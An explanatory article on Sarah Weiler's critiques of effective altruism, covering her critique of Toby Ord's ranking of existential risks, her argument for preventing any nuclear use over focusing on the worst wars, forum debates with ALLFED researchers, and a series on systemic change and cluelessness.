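# Sarah Weiler's critiques of effective altruism and of AI governance debates

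## Who Sarah Weiler is and what she has written

Sarah Weiler is a researcher who grew up in Austria and writes about nuclear risk, how people who want to do good should choose among causes, and AI governance (the laws, institutions, norms and decisions that shape how people develop and use AI). Most of her writing appears on the EA Forum, the main public discussion site of the effective altruism movement, and much of it criticizes how people in that movement reason. She has held a research fellowship in the field, co-written an entry for a contest that rewarded criticism of the movement, and answered objections at length in the comments under her posts.

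### Effective altruism and its vocabulary

Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Its resources are limited, so its members put a lot of work into deciding which problems to take on. These problems, which they call causes or cause areas, include global poverty, animal welfare, nuclear war and AI.

A common tool for ranking causes scores each one on importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is the value of solving the problem, tractability is how readily it yields to extra effort, and neglectedness is how little effort it gets now. Written out, the three multiply into an estimate of what one more dollar achieves:

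good per extra dollar = (good per percent of the problem solved) × (percent solved per percent increase in resources) × (percent increase in resources per extra dollar)

The formula works on paper because the middle units cancel, but it is harder to fill in. It requires three numbers, and for a problem like nuclear war there is very little data to get them from.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential. If the future could hold far more people than are alive today, an event that prevents that future is much worse than one that kills millions but lets civilisation recover. A longtermist who accepts this reasoning may rank a small chance of extinction as a higher priority than a large chance of an ordinary catastrophe. Many of Weiler's disagreements with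 other effective altruists begin around the numbers this ranking needs and what it leads people to treat as minor.

### From nuclear risk to AI governance

In 2022 Weiler and three co-authors spent seven weeks looking for weaknesses in one chapter of *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk. They did this for the Red Team Challenge, run by Training for Good. (To red-team an argument is to attack it to find its weak points, often while broadly agreeing with it.) The page for the EA Forum's *Criticism and Red Teaming Contest* (2022) lists the result, *A Critique of The Precipice: Chapter 6*, under Weiler's name, dated 26 June 2022.

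The chapter tries to rank existential risks by priority. Weiler and her three co-authors thought well of much of it, including the mathematics of how separate risks add up to a total. Their main complaint was that Ord says a ranking needs tractability but hardly estimates it, and estimates probabilities instead. If AI had a one in six chance of ending humanity and asteroids had one in 100,000, removing the first risk would be roughly 17,000 times as valuable as removing the second, but the ratio doesn't show what resources either would take. Where tractability is unknown, Ord falls back on a rule that gives each risk resources in proportion to its share of the total. The critics traced that rule to an article by the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, where it appears as a conjecture without a proof.

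They also objected that the chapter offers several further ways of judging a risk but no way to weigh them against each other. In their example, one person puts AI first because it has the highest probability and might give no warning, while another puts nuclear war first because it could come sooner and would leave humanity weaker against other risks. Both can cite considerations that Ord endorses. Anyone with a favourite cause, or an industry with something to protect, could therefore pick whichever consideration suits them.

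The critique also questions Ord's probabilities, which draw on expert opinion. It cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that experts often predict political and economic events less well than simple rules do, and adds that there is no evidence of useful forecasting more than about five years ahead. Some of the four thought an unreliable estimate was still better than none, while others thought it would create false confidence.

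The critics agreed that resilience deserved more attention. Supplies of food, water, medicine and energy that survive a disaster would help after many different disasters, including ones nobody has thought of, so the case for them depends less on any single forecast. This is a reasonable response to the forecasting problem, but it doesn't solve it. The critics want investment in resilience up to some "acceptable level" without specifying that level, and setting it would require much the same comparison of costs and benefits that they found lacking in Ord. Their complaint about tractability is milder than it first looks. They grant that Ord may have been sensible to skip the estimates, given how hard they are, and mainly ask him to explain why he did.

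Weiler spent that summer as a research fellow at the Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative. In *A case against focusing on tail-end nuclear war risks* (2022), she describes her project as an effort to "disentangle" nuclear risk as a cause by working out which separate dangers the phrase covers and what anyone can and should do about them. After several attempts, she settled on collecting cruxes, meaning questions that a person has to answer before making an informed choice about how to reduce the risk.

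One of the cruxes was what people working on nuclear risk should try to achieve. They could try to prevent any use of nuclear weapons in war, keep a nuclear war from growing into the worst kind, or prepare the world to survive the aftermath. Weiler listed such goals, but warned that the list was probably incomplete and said she lacked the time and skills to compare them all in depth. The resulting essay argues that preventing any nuclear war should take priority over concentrating on the most destructive ones.

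Weiler's fellowship produced an overview of the field, with one part covered in detail. A commenter later wrote that even after reading the essay, they felt ill-equipped to judge one of its claims about which interventions are more valuable. Weiler thanked them and replied that a core goal of the summer had been to help readers find their way around the field and form their own opinions. She said she would think about whether the post could have been different or needed a companion post.

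Weiler's nuclear posts are collected on the forum under the title "Wrapping my head around the nuclear risks cause area". Her profile there lists her location as Innsbruck and her job as research analyst at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. The profile is undated but older than her comments from 2026, so her job may have changed since. She mentions a course on the institutions developed since 1945 to control nuclear material and weapons, but says she is no expert.

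Her shorter comments on other people's posts show some of the same instincts. Under a post about the emotions that motivate effective altruists, Weiler questioned whether anyone becomes one through argument alone. "How can you arrive at the 'ought' solely through rational argument?" she asked, since wanting to make the world better seemed to her to require a feeling at some point. When another writer started a series on predicting the values of future generations, Weiler said she was strongly drawn to the objection that this wastes time, because our descendants' values will either resemble ours or be impossible to predict. She also said she looked forward to the instalments arguing against that objection.

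By 2026 she was also writing about AI governance. She contributed to a joint reading list that covers, among other topics, export controls on semiconductors, which governments use to limit who may buy advanced chips. In July 2026 she posted a reply to "Europe 2031", a fictional scenario whose authors want the European Union to build data centres on a large scale, and she asked for open debate about that strategy. She knows a few of its authors slightly and one of them better. She said that, because she was not in Brussels or another centre of EU policy, she had a very poor sense of how people there were discussing the scenario.

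Weiler then published a series of posts on systemic change with a group of co-authors in August and September 2026. Systemic change here means changing the institutions, rules or norms that keep producing a problem, rather than relieving its effects. The group had no follow-up project planned while the series was coming out, but it saved its ideas for further work for the final post.

### The 2022 criticism contest

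The critique of *The Precipice* was one of 341 submissions to a contest that the movement held for its critics. Lizka Vaintrob, Fin Moorhouse and Joshua Teperowski Monrad opened it on 1 June 2022 with *Announcing a contest* (2022). They planned to award $100,000 and set a deadline of 1 September. Entries could range from fact-checks to philosophical critiques or evaluations of large projects, and entrants did not need any tie to EA.

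The organisers awarded $120,000 to 31 entries and published the results on 1 October. The largest sum, $25,000, went to Alex Bates for two pieces on the cost-effectiveness model of GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities, and on how such models should handle uncertainty. Jennifer Lin and Lukas Gloor each won $20,000, Lin for a review of a well-known forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, and Gloor for a new approach to population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy about choices that affect who will exist. The critique by Weiler and her co-authors did not win a prize.

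That is fairly weak evidence of its quality. Every submission got a score from at least two judges, but not every judge read every piece, even among the winners, and the panel left some of its disagreements unresolved. One judge also suspected that the more an entry attacked EA's basic assumptions, the less likely it was to offer clear recommendations.

In *What I learned from the criticism contest*, another judge, who read 170 of the entries, reports dozens of new points but was struck that most people made the same points, some of which date back to 2011. The repetition might mean that EA ignores its critics or that critics don't read each other, and the judge doesn't rule out either.

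Weiler's doubts about numbers are partly familiar. Bates also thought that EA's models understated their uncertainty, but he proposed better statistical tools as the remedy. In her exchanges about nuclear war, Weiler argues that nobody has yet managed to list the possible consequences, let alone define them well, and that this must be done before anyone assigns them probabilities. If she is right, better tools would not help much in the cases she cares about most.

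### "The Wages of North-Atlantic Bias"

A suspicion of tidy summary figures similar to Weiler's appears in another contest entry, "The Wages of North-Atlantic Bias", but the EA Forum lists its author as Sach Wry and its date as 19 August 2022. The essay is not among the 31 prize entries. Wry is an economist who was born in India and lives there, while Weiler describes growing up in "a progressive, educated slice of Austrian society" in *A case against focusing on tail-end nuclear war risks*.

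Wry argues that average income and output hide losses borne by poorer countries. One of the essay's graphics maps the pollution caused by what Americans consume. Between 1970 and 2008, much of this pollution moved abroad, to places such as China, India and Mexico, which is partly why American air became cleaner. A second graphic tracks the labour that went into making traded goods and shows rich countries relying on a good deal of work done in poorer ones. Wry concedes that lower productivity in poorer countries explains some of both patterns. The graphics are therefore better evidence of where the burdens fall than of how much rich countries gained by shifting them.

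Wry criticizes EA's introductory web page, which used the Industrial Revolution to show how much a technology like AI could transform the world. The page mentioned the growth in output but left out the harms. Wry doesn't claim that the harms were larger, and suspects that a full count would probably still show the world economy, or an improved version of it, to be beneficial overall, but wants people to do that count before they draw the conclusion.

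## Why she opposes focusing on the worst nuclear wars

During her 2022 fellowship, Weiler met people who thought longtermists should care about nuclear weapons only as an existential risk. On this view, only the largest nuclear wars matter, because only they might cause a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight for years and crops fail. Weiler calls these wars the "tail end" of nuclear risk. In *A case against focusing on tail-end nuclear war risks*, she describes her alarm at hearing someone say that "small-scale nuclear conflict essentially doesn't matter to us". She doesn't know how common the view is. One person stated it outright, another stated it more cautiously, and several others asked her how likely a nuclear war was to cause an existential catastrophe.

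She argues instead for preventing any deployment of nuclear weapons, by which she means deliberately detonating one against an enemy in war. In *Cruxes for nuclear risk reduction efforts* (2022), she is "moderately confident" that this should be the priority for her and for most other people in the field. She bases this on a few weeks of reading, thinking and talking, and on intuitions from several years of interest in the subject. She compared this goal with only two others, preventing the worst wars and preparing for the aftermath.

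### How one use could lead to catastrophe

Weiler thinks the destruction from a single nuclear bomb is reason enough to work on nuclear risk, but grants that someone who ranks problems by size may want a stronger reason. So she also argues, in longtermist terms, that using even one bomb could contribute to existential risk.

The most direct route is escalation. A first strike could bring retaliation with no obvious stopping point, or it could set a precedent that makes leaders readier to use the weapons in later conflicts. Even without further nuclear use, one strike could damage norms against violence so badly that conventional wars spread and civilisation collapses. It could also leave societies too unstable and distrustful to handle other dangers. In Weiler's example, great powers stop cooperating and race to build advanced AI with less care for safety.

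Aron, a commenter who works at ALLFED (the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters), accepted that war could escalate but saw no plausible way for conventional war to end civilisation. He expected supply chains to fail and armies to run out of weapons well before that. Weiler replied that societies can also collapse through broken governments, failed trade and finance, or cyber warfare. She called these ideas "half-baked" and said she was relying on a rule of thumb that societies are so complex that she shouldn't rule out a collapse just because she can't picture it. She wondered whether this was bad reasoning, but leaned towards thinking it was sound.

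The rule is too permissive to be very useful, since it would keep almost any large shock on the list of existential risks. Oscar Delaney, another commenter, suggested the narrower claim that anyone who wants to avoid a large nuclear war should concentrate on preventing the first use of nuclear weapons. He found this "very defensible", though he said he didn't know enough to judge whether it was true. Every large nuclear war has to begin with a first use, so a longtermist can't treat small nuclear wars as irrelevant, but they can still argue that the best place to intervene is the point where a small war becomes a large one. The choice between the two depends on how much people can achieve at each point.

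### Why she won't estimate the odds

Weiler holds that nobody can say how likely these consequences are, or whether anything done today to prevent or prepare for them would work. If one side used a nuclear weapon, the other might retaliate or hold back. Seeing a destroyed city might strengthen people's revulsion against nuclear weapons, or the precedent might weaken it. There is almost no data on such questions, and no reliable theory for answering them. People preparing for the aftermath also can't find out how well their preparations would work until a war happens.

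This is hard to reconcile with the case she has just made. She says that the consequences of one use are large enough "in expectation" to deserve a longtermist's attention. An expected value is a sum of outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so anyone who thinks the probabilities are unknowable can't claim to know that the sum is large. She could make the weaker claim that the risk isn't negligible. That would answer someone who thinks small nuclear wars don't matter, but it wouldn't show that preventing them should come first.

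Delaney disagreed that people should give up probabilities because outcomes are hard to predict. He said the success of a start-up is also hard to predict, yet some investors do better than others, so some guesses must be better informed. He knew of no other method for making decisions, and he expected people who gave up probabilities to do systematically worse. Weiler answered that investors make many bets and learn from the results, and that people working on nuclear risk can do neither. She proposes admitting that the probabilities are unknown and deciding with that in mind.

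Delaney then proposed randomly assigning a few hundred people either to train in probability or to follow a curriculum of Weiler's choice, and checking both groups' forecasts a year or more later. He admitted that the design favoured his side, because the forecasts would be probabilities. Weiler agreed that forecasters do better with probabilities, but argued that a question like "what are all the important consequences of a first use?" isn't well defined and won't resolve on a known date, so nobody can practise on such questions or score the answers. She also thought that good decisions depend on more than accurate prediction, while Delaney thought prediction was "pretty key", and neither could think of a test that would settle their disagreement.

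Weiler is right that a good record on short, well-defined questions doesn't show skill on vague ones. But she never explains how to choose between two projects without judging which is more likely to work, and she makes such judgments herself. When Delaney restated her claim as "preventing first use is more tractable because escalation has more unknowns", she said this was pretty much what she had meant.

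### Resources, the taboo and moral numbness

Weiler also thinks that focusing on the worst wars could do harm by taking money, time and political capital away from preventing nuclear war in general. These resources were already scarce, and the MacArthur Foundation, one of the field's biggest funders, had decided to end its support by the end of 2023.

Her less obvious worry concerns the nuclear taboo, the norm against using nuclear weapons in war. She fears that research ranking the worst wars far above "smaller" ones could weaken the taboo and so make a first strike more likely. She lists four assumptions behind this argument:

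1. Norms have helped to avert nuclear war, because leaders feel public pressure, have absorbed the norms themselves, or both.
2. The way authoritative voices talk affects these norms. Calling some nuclear wars "minor" or "limited" weakens them, and so does playing down some wars by comparison with the worst.
3. Policy researchers are one of these authoritative voices.
4. Effective altruists can help to shape what policy researchers say.

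The second assumption is the weakest. Weiler supports it with writing from the 1980s on "nukespeak", the soothing language of defence experts. But researchers can say that a nuclear winter would be worse than losing one city without making the loss of a city sound acceptable. Studying the worst case might even strengthen the taboo by reminding leaders what a first strike could lead to. Weiler's own doubts about prediction also apply here. If nobody can tell whether an actual nuclear attack would strengthen or weaken the taboo, it is hard to be confident about how a research article would affect it. She claims only that the effect is plausible, and her evidence hardly supports a stronger claim.

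The last harm she describes is moral numbness. She feels unease, and at times terror, when people talk about "the likely irrelevance of India-Pakistan war scenarios" or calculate death tolls to decide whether a war deserves their attention. She links this to her upbringing in Austria, where she learned, mostly implicitly, that careless and trivialising language had helped make mass atrocities possible. She spent months trying to turn the feeling into a proper argument and says she "largely failed". She asks readers to reflect on the feeling rather than defer to it, and thinks the rest of her case stands without it.

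Delaney shared some of the unease, and thought casual talk about millions of deaths might erode the empathy altruists need. Aron answered the dismissive talk by arguing that a "nuclear autumn", with up to about 25 million tons of soot in the atmosphere, could kill around a billion people through famine and its knock-on effects if the world doesn't prepare. If that figure is roughly right, people who call such a war unimportant are wrong about its scale as well as its morality.

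Delaney also suggested that Weiler might have settled on her answer early, under the influence of her surroundings, and then looked for support. Weiler agreed that this was a real concern and added a footnote to the essay, saying that her aversion came first and that she arrived at the three reasons by asking herself why she found it "such a horrible idea" to focus on the worst case. This doesn't refute any of the reasons, but it makes it less impressive that they all point the same way, particularly since they are separate arguments and not steps in a single proof, as Delaney noted and Weiler accepted.

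### The objections from ALLFED

Aron agreed that more effort should go into preventing any nuclear war, but not at the expense of preparation. He argued that the two compete less than Weiler supposed, because anyone trying to stop the worst wars has to study how wars escalate, and that knowledge helps whether a war is going from zero to ten weapons or from ten to 100. He couldn't imagine a specialist whose work mattered only for escalation from 100 to 1,000. Weiler conceded that if he was right, her point about diverted resources was "largely moot".

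He added that being able to expand food production quickly would also help after a volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact that dimmed the sun, or if extreme weather ruined harvests in several major farming regions at once. In *Resilience to global food supply catastrophes*, Baum, Denkenberger and colleagues (2015) put the annual chance of nuclear war somewhere between one in 10,000 and one in 100, and the annual chance of an eruption on the scale of Toba, 74,000 years ago, at about one in 100,000. Giant eruptions therefore add little to the case for preparation, though harvest failures may add more.

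The same authors partly support Weiler. They want more resilience because prevention may fail and nobody can easily prevent a volcanic eruption. But they call it unwise to maximise food resilience, since that would detract from other goals, including preventing catastrophes. Aron thought preparation and prevention compete mainly for money, since preparation needs civil engineers and prevention needs policy scholars. Weiler mostly disagreed, because both need policy scholars, activists and policymakers.

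Aron also argued that preparation and the worst cases are more neglected. He had no data, but guessed that at least 100 times as many people work on preventing nuclear war and warning policymakers about it as on these. Weiler agreed about the imbalance and was glad of it. Neglect makes extra work more valuable only if the work does good, and she thought this work might do net harm.

Another commenter questioned whether the imbalance showed neglect. Deaths in conventional wars follow a power law, in which the probability density of a war with *d* deaths falls roughly as *d*^−2.6. A war exactly ten times as deadly is about 0.25% as likely. Expected harm, measured by multiplying this density by the number of deaths, falls as *d*^−1.6. If spending followed expected harm, wars 1,000 times as deadly would get about 0.0016% as much. The commenter thought nuclear wars probably grow more easily than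 conventional ones and so deserve a larger share, but wasn't sure it should be above 1%.

The tiny percentage comes from comparing exact death tolls. If one instead sorts wars into bands that each cover a tenfold range, such as one to ten million deaths, the deadlier bands are much wider, so expected harm per band falls only as *d*^−0.6. A band 1,000 times as deadly then has about 1.6% as much expected harm, which is close to the one part in 100 that Aron guessed. On this rough model the worst wars are not badly neglected, but the model leaves out future generations, the longtermist's main reason for caring about those wars.

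Aron's remaining objection was that uncertainty favours a spread of efforts, so some money should go to surviving a nuclear winter, since nobody can rule one out. Weiler was sympathetic, having argued for general resilience in her critique of *The Precipice*, and called this an unresolved tension in her mind. Preparation worried her less when its advocates presented it as general resilience than when they presented it as a way to make nuclear escalation less harmful. A spread of efforts is sensible only if each of them does some good on balance, so the case for including preparation depends largely on whether it makes war more likely or more destructive.

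### The moral hazard estimate

Moral hazard is the danger that protection against a harm makes people less careful to avoid it. If leaders believed the world could feed itself through a nuclear winter, they might build more weapons or fear war less. Another commenter on the ALLFED side quoted an estimate of this effect from a journal article they had co-written.

The estimate starts from the discovery of nuclear winter, which raised the perceived death toll of a nuclear war from hundreds of millions to billions, or about tenfold. Mikhail Gorbachev cited the research as a reason for cutting the Soviet arsenal, and arsenals shrank by about 20% while the Cold War was still on. The expected damage fell by less, perhaps 10%, because the last warheads to go would have hit places with fewer people and less to burn. Dividing one change by the other gives an elasticity, which measures how strongly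 damage responds to perceived deaths:

elasticity ≈ 10% fall in damage ÷ 1,000% rise in perceived deaths = 0.01

According to the article, moral hazard would reduce the effectiveness of a food backup plan by about 1%. Presumably, the reasoning is that the plan would remove nearly 100% of the perceived deaths, which at an elasticity of 0.01 would raise the damage by about 1%.

The arithmetic is doubtful, because percentage rises and falls are not symmetrical. In the historical case, perceived deaths rose tenfold and damage fell from 100 to 90. If a backup plan brought perceived deaths back to their old level, and leaders responded by restoring their arsenals, damage would rise about 11%, from 90 back to 100. Based on the same history, then, the moral hazard would be roughly ten times as large as the article's figure. Even so, that harm would be small compared with the benefit of a plan that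 fed most of the people who would otherwise starve.

Weiler saw no strong reason to credit nuclear winter research with the whole 20% cut, and no basis for guessing how arsenals would have changed if governments had also prepared for a nuclear winter in the 1980s. The estimate also covers only the size of arsenals and assumes that leaders in a crisis would give little thought to famine in countries outside the war, so a backup plan wouldn't make war more likely. Weiler thought nobody could simply assume this, because fear of the consequences might restrain leaders without their noticing, and nobody could measure that effect.

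She is right about the cause, because the estimate rests on a single historical episode with nothing to compare it to, and Gorbachev's statement shows only that the research was one of his reasons. But her scepticism also leaves her own worry unsupported. She admits she can't really imagine evidence that would substantially reduce it, because she doesn't think anyone can find out how large the effect is. If so, nobody has grounds for calling the effect large, and it is a weak reason to oppose work with measurable benefits. The commenter compared preparation to seat belts, which may make some people drive less safely but still leave them better off overall. Weiler herself hesitated over a similar case. When someone pointed out that better farm conditions might make slaughter easier to justify, she said she probably wouldn't give up reducing animals' suffering for that reason.

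Weiler is wary of cost-effectiveness analysis in complex systems, because it requires a full list of consequences and draws attention to the few that are easy to count. But she accepts that a result can be informative if it is stark and holds even when the inputs change a lot, and she thought one of ALLFED's papers on food met that standard. Denkenberger and Pearce (2017) give an example of such a result in *Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Alternate Food in the United States*, which studies foods that don't need sunlight, such as mushrooms grown on dead trees and bacteria fed on methane. They assume a 0.3% yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war and a 20% chance that it would cause mass starvation in the United States, and find that planning and research would cost at most $20,000 per American life saved. The usual figure is in the millions, so the work would still be comparatively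 cheap if it cost 50 times as much as they estimate.

Comparisons with other existential risks are harder to make robust. In *Long Term Cost-effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) estimate with at least 84% confidence that resilient foods do more good per dollar in the long run than work on the safety of artificial general intelligence. This estimate requires a judgment about how each affects the far future, where Weiler thinks such numbers are least reliable.

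She conceded that food preparation in the United States was tractable, but replied that food is only one problem after a nuclear war. She still put prevention first because most of the other consequences have no known remedy and some may not have occurred to anyone yet. This position is more moderate than being glad that preparation is neglected. A plan that prevents famine is worth having even if it doesn't fix failed governments or broken trade.

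### Whether the same doubts undermine prevention

Weiler thinks preventing a nuclear attack is "at least somewhat more tractable" than preparing for its aftermath. She argues that prevention starts from the present world, which people know something about, while preparation has to work in a world that an attack may have changed beyond recognition. In a footnote to *A case against focusing on tail-end nuclear war risks*, she acknowledges that it may be just as hard to predict what would stop an attack as what would happen after one, and agrees that the uncertainty about prevention is "disconcertingly high".

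This argument is strongest against detailed plans for life years after a war. It is weaker against efforts to stop escalation, which would have to work within minutes or days of the first strike, with mostly the same leaders, weapons and communication lines as before. It is also weak against food research, because researchers can test parts of it now by growing crops under the light and temperature of a simulated nuclear winter and measuring the yield.

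Prevention often gives little feedback. When a year passes without nuclear war, nobody can tell which policy was responsible. Weiler makes a similar point about disarmament campaigns. She told a commenter that past campaigns can't be judged by how far arsenals fell, because there are few cases, they aren't independent, and many other things affected the outcome. She also suspects that activism has to reach a threshold before it has visible effects, so a campaign that seems to achieve nothing may still be worthwhile. She may be right, but then her preferred work is also hard to assess while it is going on.

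Weiler had already run into this difficulty in *Cruxes for nuclear risk reduction efforts*, which lists five broad strategies for making nuclear war less likely: disarmament, stable deterrence, stronger norms, a better security environment, and measures against accidents and theft. She found the evidence too thin to rank them and recommended pursuing several at once. Aron gave the same advice about prevention and preparation. Weiler can reject it there only if preparation is harmful on balance, and her evidence for that is moral hazard and the effect on the taboo, which she says nobody can measure.

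## How she thinks effective altruists should compare causes

Weiler's doubts about cost-effectiveness estimates extend beyond nuclear war. She thinks effective altruists often compare causes too confidently, and that they give too little thought to the systems that keep producing the problems they work on. She and a group of volunteers made the second argument in *Has systemic change been neglected by EA?*, a four-post series from August and September 2026. The group had noticed that EA had few connections with other political and social movements, although many of these also want to reduce suffering. The unfunded project took nearly three years, including months to agree on a definition.

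### What the group thinks EA misses

The group's second post, *Systemic change*, defines systemic change as "a transformation of an entire system" rather than a gradual improvement of its parts. The change has to address a root cause, meaning something that, if solved, "would remove the problem indefinitely". The group doesn't claim this is the only sensible definition.

One of its examples is lead poisoning. Doctors can treat people after exposure, but removing lead from petrol, paint and water does more good, and laws that keep new lead out do more still. At the deepest level, societies would change their norms about which risks people may impose on others, until recklessly contaminating a neighbourhood became unthinkable.

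The group uses EA's usual criteria to rate systemic change as highly important, moderately tractable and probably neglected, and is less confident in each rating than in the one before. It also considers durability, which it finds awkward to fit into the framework. A changed institution can go on working, whereas a problem may return when a relief programme shrinks, but harmful changes would be just as hard to reverse.

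Durability is easier to account for than the group suggests. A programme that prevents 100 deaths a year for five years prevents 500 deaths. A reform with a 10% chance of preventing 100 deaths a year for 50 years also prevents 500 in expectation. But this calculation requires someone to estimate the reform's chance of success and how long its effects would last, and Weiler distrusts numbers of that kind.

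The group also thinks EA's usual methods miss indirect effects. It cites a long-running critique of development aid that says projects that look like neutral technical fixes can reshape local politics and weaken local institutions, even while the recipients benefit. The group thinks EA's methods overlook power as well. A few powerful economic actors can block fossil fuel taxes or AI regulation, and staff who face discrimination may keep quiet about local knowledge that would improve a project. An organisation could overlook all of this and still do well on its main performance indicators.

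The group turned these concerns into an eleven-item checklist, with items such as whether an organisation names a root cause, considers side effects and gives the people it helps more control over their lives. Some items go well beyond the definition. The group accepts that systemic change can concentrate or disperse power, but gives higher ratings only for dispersing it. A reform imposed from above could therefore get a poor rating even if it ended a problem permanently.

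### What the group's survey found

The group asked volunteers to rate how far organisations in and around EA already think this way, based on their websites. It collected 74 ratings and kept the 16 organisations with at least three ratings each. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average was 1.4 and no organisation scored above 1.93. Animal welfare groups averaged 1.5, those working on global catastrophic risks 1.3 and those in global health 1.1, though the highest and lowest scorers were both in global health.

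The raters often disagreed about the same organisation. The group measured this with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The result was 0.30, so the raters disagreed about 70% as much as they would have by chance. They agreed least on root causes, where alpha was 0.19. The group reads the survey's high internal consistency of 0.90 as a sign that the questions measured what they were meant to. But that figure shows only that scores on different questions rose and fell together, which would also happen if raters gave organisations they liked good marks on every question.

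Seven organisations also rated themselves, on a scale from 0 to 2. The group multiplied their scores by 1.5 to match the outside raters' scale, but warned that this would inflate them if people read 0, 1 and 2 the same way on both forms. Undoing the multiplication changes the picture:

| Dimension | Outside raters | Staff, after multiplying | Staff, before multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power dynamics | 0.9 | 1.9 | about 1.3 |
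| Systems thinking | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Root causes | 1.8 | 2.6 | about 1.7 |

On the unadjusted figures, staff rate their organisations clearly higher only on power.

The group sensibly draws no general conclusions from the survey, because it can't show that EA neglects systemic change. Whether EA does also depends on what counts as systemic change. The EA Forum's reference entry, also called *Systemic change*, notes that members of the movement work on macroeconomic policy, immigration and land use reform, but much less often on abolishing private property or overthrowing capitalism. The group mainly objects to the neglect of the more radical kind.

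Its proposals are modest by comparison. It suggests that organisations discuss the checklist at strategy workshops, and that funders and charity evaluators use it in their decisions. It also suggests that incubators help found organisations with a systemic approach, and that researchers repeat the work more rigorously, perhaps as a thesis.

Some readers were enthusiastic. One said the missing perspective was a main reason they were less involved in EA than they would have expected. Weiler replied that she was keen to bring in ideas from outside the movement and that integral altruism might be a start. *What is integral altruism?* describes it as an attempt to combine EA's methods, which its supporters consider powerful but incomplete, with lessons from movements that emphasise wisdom. Another reader found it odd that effective altruists hold unintended consequences against systemic change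 when longtermism has the same problem. A third thought people would change their minds if they saw concrete examples of systemic thinking making an intervention more effective.

### Gene drives, smallpox and women's suffrage

A commenter named Tobias also asked for an example, and his question exposed a problem in the definition. The group had suggested that one root cause of malaria might be the unfair distribution of resources to pay for medicine and protective equipment. Tobias thought the most plausible root-cause solution was a gene drive, a genetic modification that spreads through a wild population because far more than the usual half of offspring inherit it. Scientists could use one against the mosquitoes that carry malaria without changing any institution. He also pointed to smallpox eradication, which he called a technical intervention, though it took a lot of systems-level work.

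The best example Tobias could think of where systemic change had solved a huge problem at its root was the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but its success depends on the treaty staying in force. He suspected a deeper tension between removing a root cause, which usually means finding a very specific target such as a virus or a chemical, and the group's wish for organisations to treat problems "at large".

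Weiler offered women's suffrage as an example. She said that winning the vote permanently improved the situation of many women in Europe and seemed to address a root cause, perhaps women's oppression or political inequality. But while writing, she found it hard to say exactly how it had done so or what measurable changes it had caused. Women still faced disadvantages after they could vote, so suffrage had not removed the root cause or the whole problem. She also could not think of a more comprehensive reform that would have.

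She concluded that "addressing a root cause" is ill-defined. In the systemic interventions she could think of, the more people did about a root cause, the more recurring problems they seemed to prevent. She said the group might need a better account of root causes, or might have to drop or reword the claim that systemic change removes problems indefinitely. She also acknowledged that she might know too few examples.

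This concession is significant because, if systemic change is a matter of degree, it no longer differs in kind from the gradual improvements the group contrasts it with. Suffrage changed one important rule in political systems that otherwise stayed largely the same. "Indefinitely" is also too strict a test for almost anything, since parliaments can repeal voting rights and even smallpox could return from laboratory samples.

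Tobias called suffrage an interesting case and agreed that an intervention can do a huge amount of good without eliminating a problem. He had thought the group was claiming that systemic work seeks permanent solutions while much of EA merely fights symptoms, but when he reread the post, he found that it didn't explicitly say so. His first impression was understandable, though, because the post warns that treating symptoms may bring only short-term solutions.

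Another commenter under *Systemic change* observed that most problems probably have several root causes. A child dies of malaria because mosquitoes spread it and because the parents can't get or afford treatment, so removing either cause could prevent the death. The commenter thought a gene drive looked more cost-effective against malaria, but that ending poverty or improving health care would also do a lot of good in other ways. Looking for root causes can turn up options that a narrow analysis would miss, but to choose which of them to fund, the group still needs the kind of comparison it hoped to improve on.

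Ordinary aid can be worthwhile even if it leaves a root cause alone. *Against addressing root causes* argues that a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation is valuable if one fewer child dies, even though malaria continues. It offers the comparison of Jeffrey Dahmer, a serial killer whose killings were bad even though he was not the root cause of murder in the United States. This answers the objection that aid only treats symptoms, but not the group's more serious worry that relief might prop up a bad system and do more harm than good overall. The group raises that worry only as a question and gives no evidence that this happens.

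Part of the case for systemic work is still worth taking seriously. Some reforms last longer than aid programmes or help with several problems at once, and an analysis that counts only their first few years of effects on one problem will undervalue them. Supporters have to show that each reform has such benefits, and account for the chance that it fails or backfires.

### Cluelessness

Comparisons like these become harder when they include the distant future. Cluelessness is the problem that an action's long-run effects may be too uncertain to weigh. Ordinary uncertainty doesn't always cause it. Holding a door open might change who meets whom, and eventually who exists, but if there is no more reason to expect good effects than bad ones, it seems reasonable to ignore these possibilities. The problem is harder when there are substantial reasons to expect both good and bad effects. Saving a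 child's life has an obvious benefit, but the child may grow up to eat meat, and nobody knows how to weigh the effects on animals.

Anthony DiGiovanni has developed a strong version of the problem, which he calls the unawareness argument. As *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* presents it, the first premise is that we can justify preferring one action to another for its overall consequences only if we expect, in some sense, that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up every possible consequence, would give the first action a higher expected value. DiGiovanni then argues that our understanding of every action's consequences is too coarse for us to anticipate this verdict. An impartial altruist would then have no justification for preferring any action to any other.

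In 2026 Weiler replied to a forum writer who thought that this standard asked too much. She agreed that our evidence doesn't support a comparison of all effects on all beings, and also with the writer's further claim that even perfect information might not produce a single ranking. Adding up everyone's welfare takes something like this formula:

total welfare = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Each *u* is how well one being's life goes, and each *w* is how much that being's welfare counts. The *u*s have to be on a common scale, so knowing that someone is better off than before isn't enough. The *w*s have to cover different species. Suppose one project gives 100 people a unit of welfare each and another gives 10,000 hens a unit each. If a hen's welfare counts for 2% as much as a person's, the hen project produces 200 weighted units to the other's 100, but at 0.5% it produces only 50. More research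 on hens might narrow the range of weights, but the choice of weight is partly a moral judgment.

The choice can also affect the number of beings, *n*. Ten people with a welfare of 10 each have a lower total than 20 people with a welfare of 6 each, but a higher average. Facts about their lives can't settle whether the total or the average matters more. Weiler thought many EA discussions would benefit from "greater caution" about comparing causes and interventions.

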